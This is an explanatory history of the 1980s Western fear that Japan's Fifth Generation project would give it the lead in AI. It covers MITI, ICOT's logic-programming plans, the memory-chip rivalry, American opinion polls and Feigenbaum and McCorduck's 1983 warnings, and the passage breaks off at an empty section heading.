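# Western perceptions of a Japanese AI lead in the 1980s and how accurate they proved

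## What was Japan's Fifth Generation project?

The Fifth Generation Computer Systems project was a Japanese government programme that ran from 1982 to 1992 and aimed to build computers that reason with stored knowledge. When Japan announced it in October 1981, many scientists, journalists and legislators in the United States and Europe concluded that Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence (AI). Several governments funded AI programmes in response. Japan did not take the lead, and people later remembered the project as a failure, as Garvey notes in an article on its history.

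### The plan and the Tokyo conference

The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which guided Japanese industrial policy, sponsored the project. MITI had a reputation for backing the right industries, including steel, cars, consumer electronics and computer memory. But Japanese makers had mostly followed American and British leads in designing whole computers. In 1979 the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit backed by government and industry, formed a committee to work out what kind of computer the country would want in the 1990s. Tohru Moto-oka, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tokyo, chaired it. Its members came from universities, from companies such as Fujitsu, Hitachi and Toshiba, and from the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government research institute.

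JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) presented the committee's findings to foreign readers in English. It argued that Japan had become an economic power, so it no longer needed to chase more advanced countries and should set its own goals. A pioneering project, it said, would make the computer industry more creative and give the country "bargaining power". The committee also had domestic problems in mind: low productivity in farming, fishing and services, dependence on imported energy, and an ageing population. National pride was also a factor. Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist who had reported on the project at its start, recalled ten years later that his report had said the project would refute the accusation that Japan only exploited knowledge from abroad (Shapiro 1992).

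The word "generation" came from the habit of classifying computers by their components. Vacuum tubes marked the first generation, transistors the second and integrated circuits the third. People usually tied the fourth to the microprocessor or to very large scale integration, which packs many thousands of transistors on one chip, though some doubted that a fourth generation had happened. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, recalls a 1974 forecast that the fifth generation, due from 1982, would rely on magnetic bubble memories and laser storage. The Japanese planners instead defined the fifth generation by what the machine would do and how its parts would work together. They left exotic new circuits out of the project because these would take too long to mature.

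MITI sponsored the conference that made all this public, and *Introduction to the fifth generation* places the new project at MITI alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. The supercomputing project, called Superspeed, was separate and aimed at fast scientific calculation. According to the programme printed in JIPDEC (1982), the conference ran in Tokyo from 19 to 22 October 1981 and included an address by the minister, a keynote by Moto-oka and two days of research plans. The six invited lecturers all came from abroad, three from American universities and one each from West Germany, France and Britain. One of the Americans was Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who soon became the best-known person to warn of the Japanese challenge.

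### The state of AI in 1981

AI was then a small field in which Americans led. John McCarthy (1983), a founder of the field, wrote in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* that the federal government had until recently been almost the only source of money for basic computing research in the United States. In AI, most of that money came from the Defense Department. The field's standing was modest after its promoters oversold it in the 1960s and suffered a backlash in the 1970s. Gaines describes Western computer scientists' surprise when Japan made AI the centre of a national programme.

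Expert systems had begun to change AI's fortunes. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to one narrow field, such as diagnosing an illness or working out the structure of a chemical compound. Feigenbaum led one of the groups that pioneered them. By 1983, McCarthy observed, they were starting to produce results that companies would pay for. But they were still brittle. A program with rules about blood infections could do nothing with a broken leg, and somebody had to extract every rule from a specialist and type it in.

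### How the machine would work

The planners wanted to build what they called a knowledge information processing system, or KIPS, which would draw inferences from stored knowledge. Computers at the time mostly did arithmetic and kept records. Each of the system's three parts would replace part of an ordinary computer. An inference machine would replace the central processor, and a knowledge base machine, holding facts and rules, would replace memory and files. An "intelligent interface" would let people speak, write or draw what they wanted.

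The Japanese chose logic programming for the project. In logic programming, the programmer writes facts and rules instead of the series of commands used in a conventional program, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof of the answer. Suppose a hospital program contains the rule that nobody allergic to penicillin should receive the drug amoxicillin, and the fact that Mrs Sato is allergic to penicillin. If asked whether she may have amoxicillin, the computer combines the rule and the fact to derive that she may not, which counts as one logical inference. If the records show only that she once had a severe reaction to a penicillin injection, the computer needs a second rule, that such a reaction indicates an allergy, and the answer takes two inferences.

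Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, came from Europe. McCarthy credits logic programming to Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London. He reports that some Japanese university scientists thought the project still relied too much on Western ideas.

The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS. JIPDEC defined one LIPS as one syllogism per second, a syllogism being a step like the one about Mrs Sato. The committee estimated that each inference took an ordinary computer 100 to 1,000 machine instructions, and that the machines of the time ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS. The target was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, which was at least a thousand times faster and equivalent to between ten billion and a trillion instructions per second.

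Faster circuits alone would not make the machines fast enough, since the speed of light limits how quickly signals can cross a machine. The committee therefore turned to parallel processing, in which many processors work on one problem at the same time. Logic seemed well suited to this, because if three rules might settle a question, three processors can try one each. The most ambitious design in the plan called for 1,000 to 10,000 processors under "dataflow" control, an idea developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In a dataflow machine, an operation starts as soon as its inputs arrive, whereas a conventional processor works through a list of instructions in order.

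### The published goals

JIPDEC broke the work into 26 research themes and attached numbers to many of them. These are the main final targets:

| Area | Final target |
|---|---|
| Inference | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS |
| Knowledge base | 20,000 rules and 100 million items of data |
| Translation | Several languages and 100,000 words, 90 per cent accurate with people correcting the rest, at no more than 30 per cent of the cost of human translation |
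| Speech | A typewriter that takes dictation with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words; identification of several hundred speakers |
| Question answering | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 inference rules, in a range of professional fields |
| Pictures | About 100,000 stored images, each retrievable in a tenth of a second on average |
| The board game go | Play at about amateur grade 1 |
| Chips | Designs with ten million transistors on one chip |

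The list mixes two kinds of task. Inference speed, storage and chip design were engineering targets. They were hard and expensive, but a competent team could plan the work and measure its progress. McCarthy called building parallel logic machines a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that it would succeed. The committee also wanted machines that could handle matters of common sense without instructions. Common sense is the everyday knowledge that lets a person see what a sentence must mean or which facts matter. McCarthy thought this goal needed fundamental scientific discoveries, which nobody can schedule. When he visited the project's laboratory and asked who was working on the problem, he was told that no one was.

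Translation and speech processing depend largely on common sense. Compiling a dictionary of 100,000 words takes only labour, but choosing the right sense of a word often requires knowing what the text is about. The Japanese planners knew how earlier attempts had gone. JIPDEC conceded that researchers had once thought machine translation within easy reach and then found it too difficult, and that language programs still worked only with small vocabularies and narrow subjects. It gave three reasons why AI had not become practical: researchers lost interest once they had solved a problem in principle, existing computers were badly suited to inference, and entering all the data took too many people. It judged the lack of computer performance to be the most damaging of the three.

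Much of the plan depended on that judgement. If AI was failing mainly because computers were too slow, a machine a thousand times faster would make the rest possible, and it made sense to build the machine first. If researchers instead didn't understand how to represent ordinary knowledge and pick out the relevant part of it, speed would help much less. Suppose a program faces ten possible rules at every step of a proof and has no good way to choose among them. Each further step multiplies the work by ten, so a thousandfold gain in speed lets it search only three steps deeper. Faster machines would certainly have made experiments easier, as the committee hoped, but the LIPS figure measures how quickly a computer takes steps, not whether those steps help solve the problem.

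Later descriptions from inside the project focus more on the machine and its software. *Aim of the Project*, in the project's archive, gives the goal as a new computer technology that combines knowledge processing with parallel processing, with a prototype by the end to evaluate it. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's director, wrote in *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems* (1987) that the project proposed basic technologies for future advanced systems, including translation systems. Donahue argues in *The Next Generation Computer* that "AI" did not mean quite the same thing in Japan as in the United States, and that American visitors who looked for their own research goals in the project did not find them.

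### ICOT and the three phases

The project began in April 1982. MITI and the computer companies set up a laboratory in Tokyo, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to run it. Its director was Fuchi, who had headed the information sciences division at the Electrotechnical Laboratory and sat on Moto-oka's committee. He started with about 40 researchers, all under 35, on loan from the leading computer companies for three years at a time. McCarthy admired this arrangement as innovative but thought it ill suited to research on common sense. Moto-oka chaired the main policy committee, and committees below it dealt with social needs, computer architecture and theory. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received 54.15 billion yen and employed around 100 young engineers over the decade.

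The schedule had three phases, of about three, four and three years:

- In the initial phase researchers would study several possible designs side by side and build their own tools, above all a personal computer that ran a logic language. Gaines gives ICOT's first targets as a machine with a single processor running at 30,000 LIPS in December 1983 and a first parallel machine in late 1984.
- In the intermediate phase they would build small prototypes of each part and cut six candidate architectures to three. The interim goals were much lower than the final ones: a translation aid with 5,000 words, for instance, and a question-answering system with 2,000 words and 1,000 rules.
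- In the final phase they would narrow the choice to one or two architectures and join hardware and software in a complete prototype. JIPDEC set 1990 as the target year and expected fifth generation computers to come into wide use during the decade that followed.

The planners allowed for failure. They wanted a strict review at each stage and wrote that discovering early that an approach did not work was as important as succeeding.

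This schedule was to end with a prototype. Garvey stresses that the project planned no commercial technologies, and he describes it as the first large national AI programme that was open, international and free of military influence. He is right that the plan included no products, but JIPDEC did have commercial hopes. It expected fifth generation machines to become the core computers of the 1990s and hoped that the computer industry would by then be the mainstay of all industrial activity. The companies that lent engineers to ICOT would also get them back with three years of training.

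Japan invited foreigners to take part, within limits. The committee thought an international project would be difficult and preferred a national one whose course Japan could decide for itself. It proposed to bring in researchers from all countries on the basis of talent, run joint studies on subjects such as translation, and perhaps contract some research to institutes abroad. It also recommended publicity in other countries to prevent misconceptions about the project. JIPDEC records that Jacques-Louis Lions, president of the French computing institute INRIA, asked at the closing panel of the Tokyo conference whether a country that cooperated with Japan would have access to all of the results, and what would happen once the work came close to industrial development. ICOT's policy was to make its research results available to scientists everywhere.

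## Why did Western observers expect Japan to win?

Western observers expected Japan to lead in AI mainly because Japanese companies had already overtaken American ones in several other industries, most recently in memory chips. MITI had sponsored research on chips, and the companies that had just won the memory market were now lending engineers to ICOT. This industrial record was weaker evidence about AI than it looked, because these companies had mostly succeeded with products that others had already shown to be possible.

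### Steel, cars and consumer electronics

In 1983 a trade subcommittee of the US House of Representatives asked the International Trade Commission, a federal agency, to study how Japan promoted chosen industries. The commission's report, *Foreign Industrial Targeting and Its Effects on U.S. Industries* (Suomela, Cunningham and colleagues, 1983), described the growth of Japanese industry. Japan's share of world steel exports rose from about 1 per cent in the 1950s to about 22 per cent in 1977-81, while the American share fell from about 15 per cent to less than 2 per cent. Japan's output of cars and trucks grew almost every year from 1958 to 1981. From 1980 Japan built more motor vehicles than the United States, previously the world's largest producer, although this comparison leaves out vehicles that American companies built abroad. By 1981 steel, cars, electronics and machinery made up over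 80 per cent of Japan's exports.

Consumer electronics was the first high-technology industry that Americans gave up. Most observers considered it lost by the mid-1970s, according to the Economic Policy Institute (1989), a Washington think tank. The home video recorder followed, with Sony's first Betamax machine in 1975 and the Victor Company of Japan's rival VHS machine in 1976 (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan). The Washington Post reported that many analysts thought American scientists were as inventive as ever, but that American managers would not fund good ideas long enough to make them profitable. In their view, Japan was winning through development and manufacturing rather than better research.

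### Memory chips

Chips alarmed Americans more, because American companies had invented them and every computer needed them. A dynamic random-access memory chip, or DRAM, holds the data a computer is working on. In 1970 the American company Intel developed one that stored about a thousand bits, or 1K. The industry then quadrupled the capacity roughly every three years, to 4K, then 16K, then 64K.

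*World Top Position in DRAM*, Makimoto's memoir of managing Hitachi's memory business, describes how the company started as a follower. Hitachi's first DRAM came out in 1973, three years after Intel's, and worked as a replacement for it. In the 4K generation, American companies sold chips with different layouts, and Hitachi spread its engineers across six product series trying to keep up with them all. A design from the American company Mostek prevailed. Hitachi then took an active part when manufacturers met to agree on standards.

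With the specifications largely settled, companies competed on how well and how cheaply they could make the chips. American computer makers bought Japanese DRAMs for their quality, delivery and price, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. IBM, the world's largest computer company, was a Hitachi customer.

Japanese companies quickly gained share in the chip market. Julian Gresser, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, wrote in the House Ways and Means Subcommittee on Trade's *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy* (1980) that they had recently taken about 42 per cent of the market for 16K chips. In 1981 they had 69.5 per cent of the market for 64K chips, and Hitachi alone had 40 per cent, according to figures Makimoto takes from *Fortune*. The magazine warned in December 1981 that losing the 64K chip market would also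 endanger the American computer industry.

The 64K market was still very small in 1981. Hitachi led it with about 200,000 chips in a quarter, while IBM alone had forecast needing 4 million of Hitachi's older memory parts that year, each made from two 16K chips. Across all types of chip, Suomela and colleagues put Japan's share of world shipments at 25 to 30 per cent by value and the United States' share at more than 60 per cent. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that Japan had made less impressive progress in logic chips, which process data rather than store it.

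But people who extrapolated from the 64K chip were right about memory. By the museum's figures, Japan had 80 per cent of the DRAM market by 1987, and in 1986 it overtook the United States as the largest supplier of chips of all kinds. US companies that made chips for sale held 100 per cent of the American DRAM market in 1975 but only 5 per cent in 1986, according to the Cato Institute. The United States did not regain the overall lead in chips until 1993.

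### The VLSI project

Many Americans credited MITI with this success because it had backed a joint research project on very large scale integration (VLSI) from 1976 to 1980. The project began with a leak from IBM. Tanimitsu's Japanese history of the project, *超LSI国家プロジェクト*, describes an anonymous document of 40 to 50 pages that reached MITI, the national telephone company and the computer makers in the spring of 1974. According to the document, IBM planned to use one-megabit chips in its next computers, with about a thousand times the capacity of Intel's first DRAM. The information came from an antitrust case that Telex, a maker of computer peripherals, had brought against IBM in 1972. IBM had to explain its plans in court, including its plan to develop the chip by 1980.

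MITI and the companies therefore had a target and a date. METI, MITI's successor, lists seven members of the research association: Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Toshiba and two joint ventures. It puts total spending at about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion, or 40 per cent. The five companies and the Electrotechnical Laboratory sent researchers to a joint laboratory. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* says the project was admired in Japan and abroad but later became a major grievance in the trade dispute with the United States.

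ICOT looked like a repeat of the VLSI project, with the same sponsor, a joint laboratory, engineers from competing companies and a director from the Electrotechnical Laboratory. If the VLSI project had won the memory market in four years, a ten-year project on the same lines might do as much for AI. In *Washington verses Tokyo*, Tsongas and Tyson (1984) called Japan's success with the 64K chip "a direct result" of MITI's programme and said the Fifth Generation project should be of special concern to Americans. Paul Tsongas was a US senator at the time.

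The project probably did not deserve so much of the credit. Suomela and colleagues agreed that it had succeeded in developing the 64K chip, but noted that a company outside the project had become a major supplier. Hitachi's central laboratory was already studying 64K memory in 1976, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. Makimoto describes Hitachi's chip as the product of a company-wide effort that began in July 1978 and succeeded in May 1979, using the company's own laboratories and factory. Shared research on making very fine circuits may still have helped everyone, but Hitachi had strong reasons of its own to build the chip and would probably have tried without MITI.

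### MITI's reputation

In 1982 the American political scientist Chalmers Johnson published *MITI and the Japanese Miracle*, a history of the ministry from 1925 to 1975. He argued that Japan had a "developmental state", in which an elite bureaucracy set economic goals and steered private companies towards them. The book gave scholarly support to an idea that was already common in Washington. Tsongas and Tyson called MITI "the Darth Vader of the Japanese economy", though they admitted that most Americans had little idea how it worked, or whether it directed companies or mostly passed on what companies had already agreed.

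Computers were the strongest example of MITI's influence. Gresser reports that in 1960 imports supplied 70 per cent of Japan's digital computers and IBM controlled many of the basic patents. The government raised the tariff from 15 to 25 per cent and told its own departments to buy Japanese machines. MITI let IBM manufacture in Japan only if it licensed its patents to Japanese companies. In 1961 MITI persuaded the manufacturers to set up a joint leasing company, which bought their computers and rented them out, so customers did not have to pay the full price up front. A series of joint research projects followed. Gresser judged that by 1980 many Japanese computers and chips matched or surpassed foreign ones. He expected Japan's new industries, which computers would help to design and run, to "soon establish Japan's preeminence" in the world economy.

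Suomela and colleagues accepted that government support had been instrumental in building the computer industry. Elsewhere they found a much patchier record:

- Japanese carmakers had benefited from protection against imports, but they often ignored MITI's advice and followed their own interests.
- In steel, MITI's efforts to coordinate investment seemed aimed at restricting the growth of capacity.
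- The aircraft industry had received support for much of the post-war period and had few commercial successes.
- Aluminium producers remained in trouble despite government help, because electricity in Japan was expensive.

They also criticised the usual argument for industrial policy, which picked out successful industries in successful countries and asserted that government support had caused the success. More rigorous comparisons had failed to show any overall benefit. An AI forecaster who remembered Japan's success in cars and chips but forgot its failure in aircraft would therefore expect too much from MITI's next project.

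MITI had already run an AI project, the Pattern Information Processing System, which Gresser says lasted from 1971 to 1980 and cost 35 billion yen. It aimed to develop a machine that could recognise Japanese characters, solid objects and human speech. Gresser credited it and two other programmes with helping to close the gap with IBM in hardware. Yet the Fifth Generation plan still listed speech and pictures among the problems for the next decade. The project was better evidence than memory chips of how well MITI's methods worked on perception and language.

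### Espionage and the hearings in Congress

Many Americans also suspected Japanese companies of competing unfairly. A February 1978 *Fortune* article on Japanese spies in Silicon Valley suggested that foreign companies were stealing the chip industry's secrets. Gresser wrote that a "new and vicious trade war" had seemed imminent. Congress held hearings on chips, computers and trade with Japan in 1978 and 1979. At one in October 1978, the Senate heard that American industry was moving money out of basic research in the hope of quick returns, but that semiconductors and computers were a sharp exception. The danger was therefore that Japan would overtake the United States in the industries where American companies were still doing well.

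Reports from the Commerce Department, the International Trade Commission and others followed in 1979, predicting intense competition in chips, computers and telecommunications. Gresser's study grew out of this work. He saw no evidence that a foreign takeover of these industries was imminent, but he thought existing trade law could not deal with the problem and wanted the United States to adopt an industrial policy of its own.

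The suspicion of spying gained support in June 1982, when the FBI arrested employees of Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric in California. They had paid undercover agents for confidential documents about IBM's computers, and Hitachi pleaded guilty the following year. To many Americans, the case showed how far Japanese companies would go to win. It also showed that Hitachi, a leading Japanese computer maker and one of the companies the Fifth Generation project depended on, still badly wanted to know what IBM was going to build.

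By 1983 the concern had spread well beyond the chip makers. The Senate Finance Committee's *National Research Council Report on International Competition in Advanced Technology* (1983) records a hearing on 14 April with members of a panel of 22 experts from industry, banking, law, labour and universities. John Steiner, a vice president of the aircraft maker Boeing, told the senators that foreign governments were concentrating political, financial and industrial resources on chosen products. He said the next decade might determine whether the United States would lead or merely "observe the progress of the world". Frank Press, president of the National Academy of Sciences, wanted negotiations over questionable foreign trade practices but said that America's future performance would depend mainly on its own actions.

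### Public opinion

Fear of Japanese industry kept growing after the first warnings about AI and peaked around 1989 to 1992. A trade dispute over chips kept it in the news. American manufacturers filed complaints in 1985, the two governments signed an agreement in 1986, and in 1987 the United States imposed tariffs on Japanese goods because it thought Japan had broken the agreement.

Time's *A Mix of Admiration, Envy and Anger*, the Pew Research Center (1989), The Holmes Report's *Japan Inc Meets Our Town USA* (1990) and Gallup give these results from polls of Americans:

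| Date | Question in substance | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Should the United States encourage or discourage Japanese investment? | 50% discourage, 15% encourage | Time |
| About 1987 | Do you favour a tariff that would make Japanese products more expensive? | 48% in favour, 44% opposed | Time |
| 1989 | Is increased foreign investment in the United States good or bad? | 70% bad | Pew Research Center |
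| By 1989 | Which is more serious, the economic threat from Japan or the military threat from the Soviet Union? | 68% Japan | The Holmes Report |
| 1991 | Is Japan an economic threat to the United States? | 77% yes | Gallup |
| 2016 | Is Japan an economic threat to the United States? | 24% yes | Gallup |

The comparison with the Soviet Union attracted the most attention. In a poll for the Japanese broadcaster NHK on 20-22 March 1990, ABC News (1990) gave Americans a similar choice, asking whether Japan's economy or the Soviet armed forces threatened the country more. But answers to such a question depend on both fears, and fear of military threats was falling. The Los Angeles Times' *Fear of Military Threats Plummets but Nation Worries About Japan* reported on a Gallup poll in which few Americans showed much fear of any military threat from abroad. Some people may have chosen Japan because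 they had stopped worrying about the Soviet Union. Gallup's 1991 question avoids this problem because it was only about Japan, and more than three quarters of Americans still said yes.

The public also overestimated what Japan had achieved. The Pew Research Center's 1989 report found that a "huge proportion" of Americans saw Japan as the world's leading economic power, although the American economy was still much larger. But not all opinion was fearful. In the survey *Time* reported, 52 per cent thought new Japanese-owned factories were good for the American economy, and 62 per cent said they would be willing to work for a Japanese company.

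Economic events only partly explain the mood. *Anatomy of a Scare* (2009), a history of American fears about Japan between 1980 and 1993, treats economic anxiety as one of several causes and links the scare to older "Yellow Peril" prejudice against Asians. Still, the fear had a factual basis. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 11 high-technology industries and found that Japan had gained on the United States in most of them during the 1980s. The polls in the table covered trade, investment and economic power, and most were taken years after the first forecasts about AI. They show how widely Americans came to believe in Japan's industrial strength, but not why specialists in 1981 expected that strength to extend to AI.

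### From chips to AI

The argument that did persuade people went roughly like this:

1. Japan had repeatedly entered industries in which it was behind, planned for the long term and overtaken the leaders.
2. It had just done so in memory chips, at the frontier of electronics, after MITI organised joint research.
3. The Fifth Generation project had the same sponsor, many of the same companies and a similar laboratory.
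4. Japan would therefore take the lead in AI.

Tsongas and Tyson thought Japan would stay at the front of technology through its formula of looking a decade ahead, reaching a consensus with industry and setting up a programme to meet the goals. They knew that Japan owed many of its gains to American research, but they believed it was now moving on to develop its own technologies, with the Fifth Generation project as a leading example.

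Another argument concerned the supply of parts. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) write that many Americans saw the chip industry's troubles in Cold War terms. If chips fell to Japan, the industries that built computers and other electronic systems would fall next, and presumably AI would too. Gresser worried that foreign companies or their governments might refuse to sell the United States their best technology. In practice, Japanese companies were eager to sell memory chips, and American laboratories could buy them like anyone else. Owning the chip factories would help Japan in AI only if it kept the best chips for itself or learned something from making them that AI researchers needed.

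The main argument is weakest at its last step. Hitachi's engineers could test their first DRAM against Intel's, and the planners of the VLSI project believed they knew what IBM would build and when. In both cases the companies knew what the product had to do and had good reason to think it could be made, so success depended on making it well, cheaply and soon. By 1981 Japan had caught up with the leaders in memory chips and was no longer merely copying, which made the forecast about AI more plausible. But even in memory, the next goal was clearly a chip that did the same job with four times as many bits. Nobody could specify common sense that precisely. No company or laboratory anywhere had a machine that understood ordinary conversation, so Japan had no leader to catch up with in this part of AI.

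## What did Feigenbaum and McCorduck warn of in 1983?

Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1983) warned in *The Fifth Generation* that Japan's project could make the country the world's dominant industrial power, and that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it started a large project of its own. They rejected the objection that Japan had no leader to catch up with in AI, arguing that American laboratories had already built the first reasoning machines, in the form of expert systems, and that Japan intended to improve and mass-produce them.

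### The authors

Edward Feigenbaum had studied under Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, and taught computer science at Stanford. In 1965, with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the chemist Carl Djerassi, he started DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of a chemical compound from the output of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules up and measures the fragments. DENDRAL generated the structures that the compound's formula allowed, sometimes an enormous number, and used chemists' knowledge to discard most of them. For example, one rule removed every structure with two oxygen atoms joined together, because such a compound would be too unstable to survive in the instrument. The program then predicted the output for each remaining structure and compared it with the actual output.

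Feigenbaum described what he learned from this in a 2007 oral history (Computer History Museum, 2013). Between about 1966 and 1968, his group kept adding Djerassi's knowledge to the program while leaving its search method almost unchanged, and the answers kept improving. He concluded that "in the knowledge lies the power", meaning that a program needs a great deal of specific knowledge more than clever general reasoning. He also believed that a patient interviewer could get this knowledge out of any expert, including the parts the expert used without noticing.

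Much of the book's confidence depends on these two beliefs. If they are right, making a machine intelligent in a new field mainly takes labour, which a well-organised country can supply. But labour will not be enough if experts know things they cannot put into words, or if machines also need the common sense that McCarthy was trying to program.

Feigenbaum had also helped to found two companies that sold AI software, Teknowledge and IntelliGenetics (later IntelliCorp). He demonstrated a system that Teknowledge was building for the French oil company Elf Aquitaine on *Fifth-Generation Computers and Expert Systems*, an episode of the American television programme *The Computer Chronicles* apparently broadcast in late 1983. An offshore rig could cost more than $100,000 a day, and the company had too few specialists to send one to every stuck drill. The program held the specialists' rules and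 could advise a crew anywhere in the world. If the crew asked why it needed a particular fact, it displayed the chain of rules that had led to the question. The system was a prototype that diagnosed only stuck drills, but it shows what Feigenbaum meant by packaging and selling knowledge.

Pamela McCorduck, a science writer and an old friend of Feigenbaum's, had known people in AI since 1960 and had written *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of the field. For the new book, Feigenbaum supplied most of the technical ideas and the knowledge of Japan. McCorduck spent dozens of hours, perhaps hundreds, listening to him lecture and asking questions, and then did the writing.

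### From the Tokyo conference to the book

Feigenbaum had contacts in Japan and saw the project's plan early. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) reports that the Japanese planners consulted him and other Western specialists. Feigenbaum praised the project's prospects in his lecture at the Tokyo conference in October 1981 and called for more international collaboration. Garvey adds that as soon as Feigenbaum got home, he began touring American computer science departments at his own expense to raise the alarm. He could consistently admire the plan and worry about its effect on American companies, but he spoke of the threat at home after speaking of cooperation in Tokyo.

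In her memoir *This Could Be Important*, McCorduck (2019) traces the book to a phone call in spring 1982, when Feigenbaum told her that the project might "vault them ahead". Her agent offered the proposal to sixteen publishers and held an auction on 31 March. Several bidders had turned down *Machines Who Think*, but by then both AI and Japan were popular subjects, and a book that combined them was easy to sell.

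Feigenbaum and McCorduck visited ICOT in August 1982, four months after it opened, and described the visit in a condensed version of *The Fifth Generation* in the magazine *Creative Computing* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984). They found the researchers at long tables with only a couple of Apple IIs, two or three minicomputers and four terminals connected to a larger machine elsewhere, though more equipment was on its way. They conceded that it did not look like a place for a revolution. Some of the companies had lent staff only because MITI pressed them to, and expected the project to embarrass Japan.

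According to McCorduck's memoir, people at Hitachi said MITI had "made them do it". They saw themselves as followers of IBM and would take up AI willingly only when IBM did. NEC, by contrast, was determined to make the project succeed. McCorduck remembers thinking the whole enterprise was "terribly fragile". The condensed version mentions the reluctant companies but gives far more space to the director, Fuchi, and the devotion of his young staff. "If it can be done, Fuchi will do it," Feigenbaum and McCorduck wrote. When his hardware team proposed to build the first prototype in two years, which they already considered reckless, he angrily told them to do it in a year and a half.

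### Knowledge as the new source of wealth

Feigenbaum and McCorduck began by arguing that the wealth of nations, which Adam Smith had traced to land, labour and capital, would in future depend on "information, knowledge, and intelligence". They took much of this from the Harvard sociologist Daniel Bell, who had described a "postindustrial" society in which most people work in services and theoretical knowledge drives the economy. Farming had employed nearly 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 but only 3 per cent by the early 1980s, and labour economists expected manufacturing to shrink in the same way. They reasoned that most people in rich countries already worked mainly with knowledge, so a machine that multiplied their output would do more for an economy than any improvement in factories.

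Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought such machines were close. They compared AI in 1983 to the car in 1890, when the first cars already ran but were hand-built and hard to operate. The Japanese, they wrote, had seen a mass-market product in these early AI systems, as Henry Ford had in the cars of Benz and Daimler. They also argued that cars had transformed everyday life by being ten times as fast as walking, while the planned increase in computer speed was at least a thousandfold. Thornburg (1983), in a column on the book also called *The Fifth Generation*, put an Apple II at only about 100 logical inferences per second, so the increase over a personal computer would be even greater.

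The argument from speed fits badly with Feigenbaum's own discovery. On The Computer Chronicles, he said that an expert system's power came mainly from its knowledge and that the inference procedure was secondary. Making inference a thousand times faster adds no knowledge to a system. By his own principle, Americans should have worried less about ICOT's processors than about its plans for collecting knowledge, which were much vaguer.

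The comparison with cars is more persuasive, because expert systems existed and some of them earned money. But Ford's cars did the same thing as Daimler's, only more cheaply and reliably, whereas the Japanese machine was supposed to hold conversations, understand pictures and learn, none of which expert systems did well. An improved expert system could still have been a valuable product, but it would have resembled the drilling advisor more than the machine Feigenbaum and McCorduck described.

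### Why Japan would lead

Feigenbaum and McCorduck argued that Japan had the strongest reasons to move first. It had 110 million people on an area slightly smaller than Montana, with little farmland and almost no natural resources. It depended on trade, and it could not keep ahead of its competitors without raising productivity in the areas it had neglected. "Japan's survival as a nation is at stake," they wrote. In the passages that Garvey quotes from the book's opening pages, they concluded that Japan had no choice but to both dominate the existing computer industry and establish a "knowledge industry." Like Shapiro, they also stressed national pride.

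This need explains why Japan would try hard, but it doesn't show that Japan would succeed. As evidence that it could, Feigenbaum and McCorduck cited the country's respect for learning. Japanese newspapers sold about as many copies as American ones to half as many people, and Japanese schoolchildren did well in mathematics and science. These facts suggest a good supply of engineers, but they have little bearing on whether those engineers could solve AI problems that no one else had solved.

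The Japanese government planned to spend about $450 million on the project over ten years, and Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected companies to match or even double that amount. They called the project "an exquisite piece of economic strategy" because better computers would give Japan leverage over every industry that used them. Feigenbaum gave a more commercial explanation on television. He said Japan wanted a larger share of the world computer market, but taking customers from a leader like IBM was very hard, so Japan's best chance was to enter a field IBM had neglected, such as AI.

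The strategy was sensible, but it needed companies willing to move before IBM did, and Hitachi had just told Feigenbaum and McCorduck that it would rather wait. They may also have underestimated IBM. McCorduck recalls meeting its head of research, Ralph Gomory, at a party in April 1983. He denied that the company was biased against AI and described the competition with Japan as a life-and-death struggle.

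Feigenbaum and McCorduck also argued that a small early advantage in knowledge technology would grow until it was decisive. Their warning depended on this, because an early lead matters much less if others can soon catch up. They reasoned that computing power doubled every two years while its price halved, so a country that hesitated would quickly fall behind. But they did not explain very clearly why the leader would keep its lead. Fast progress can also help a latecomer, who buys better parts for less money and avoids the pioneer's mistakes. The Japanese industrial successes that had made Americans afraid were largely cases of followers overtaking leaders, as Hitachi had done in memory chips after a late start.

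### What the United States stood to lose

Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought that if the United States did nothing, it would lose its computer industry and with it most of its advantage in everything else. They described the result as "the first great postindustrial agrarian society", a country that sold food to others who made the advanced goods. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, quoted them predicting "the end, the wimpish end, of the American century" in his review of their book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983.

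Feigenbaum and McCorduck also argued that national defence required an American project, in a six-page chapter summarised in Weizenbaum's review. Israel had recently shot down 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own, which they credited largely to the people who had managed the electronic side of the battle. They expected computers to take over that work. They also argued that precise weapons would save money, since an army would need fewer of them. In their view, the Defense Department had to have the newest developments and be able to shape them to its needs. It could not let the technology "slip away to the Japanese or to anyone else", and they thought Japan had a casual attitude towards technical secrets.

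Only this last part is about Japan. The American armed forces could use AI in weapons whether or not Japanese companies had it too. The United States would have lost access to the technology only if it had fallen well behind and Japan had then refused to sell. In 1983 the United States led the field, and the Defense Department was the main funder of AI there. Feigenbaum himself said on The Computer Chronicles that he thought the United States was ahead in expert systems and had been for some time, though it would have to "move pretty fast" to stay ahead.

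### The case for acting on partial success

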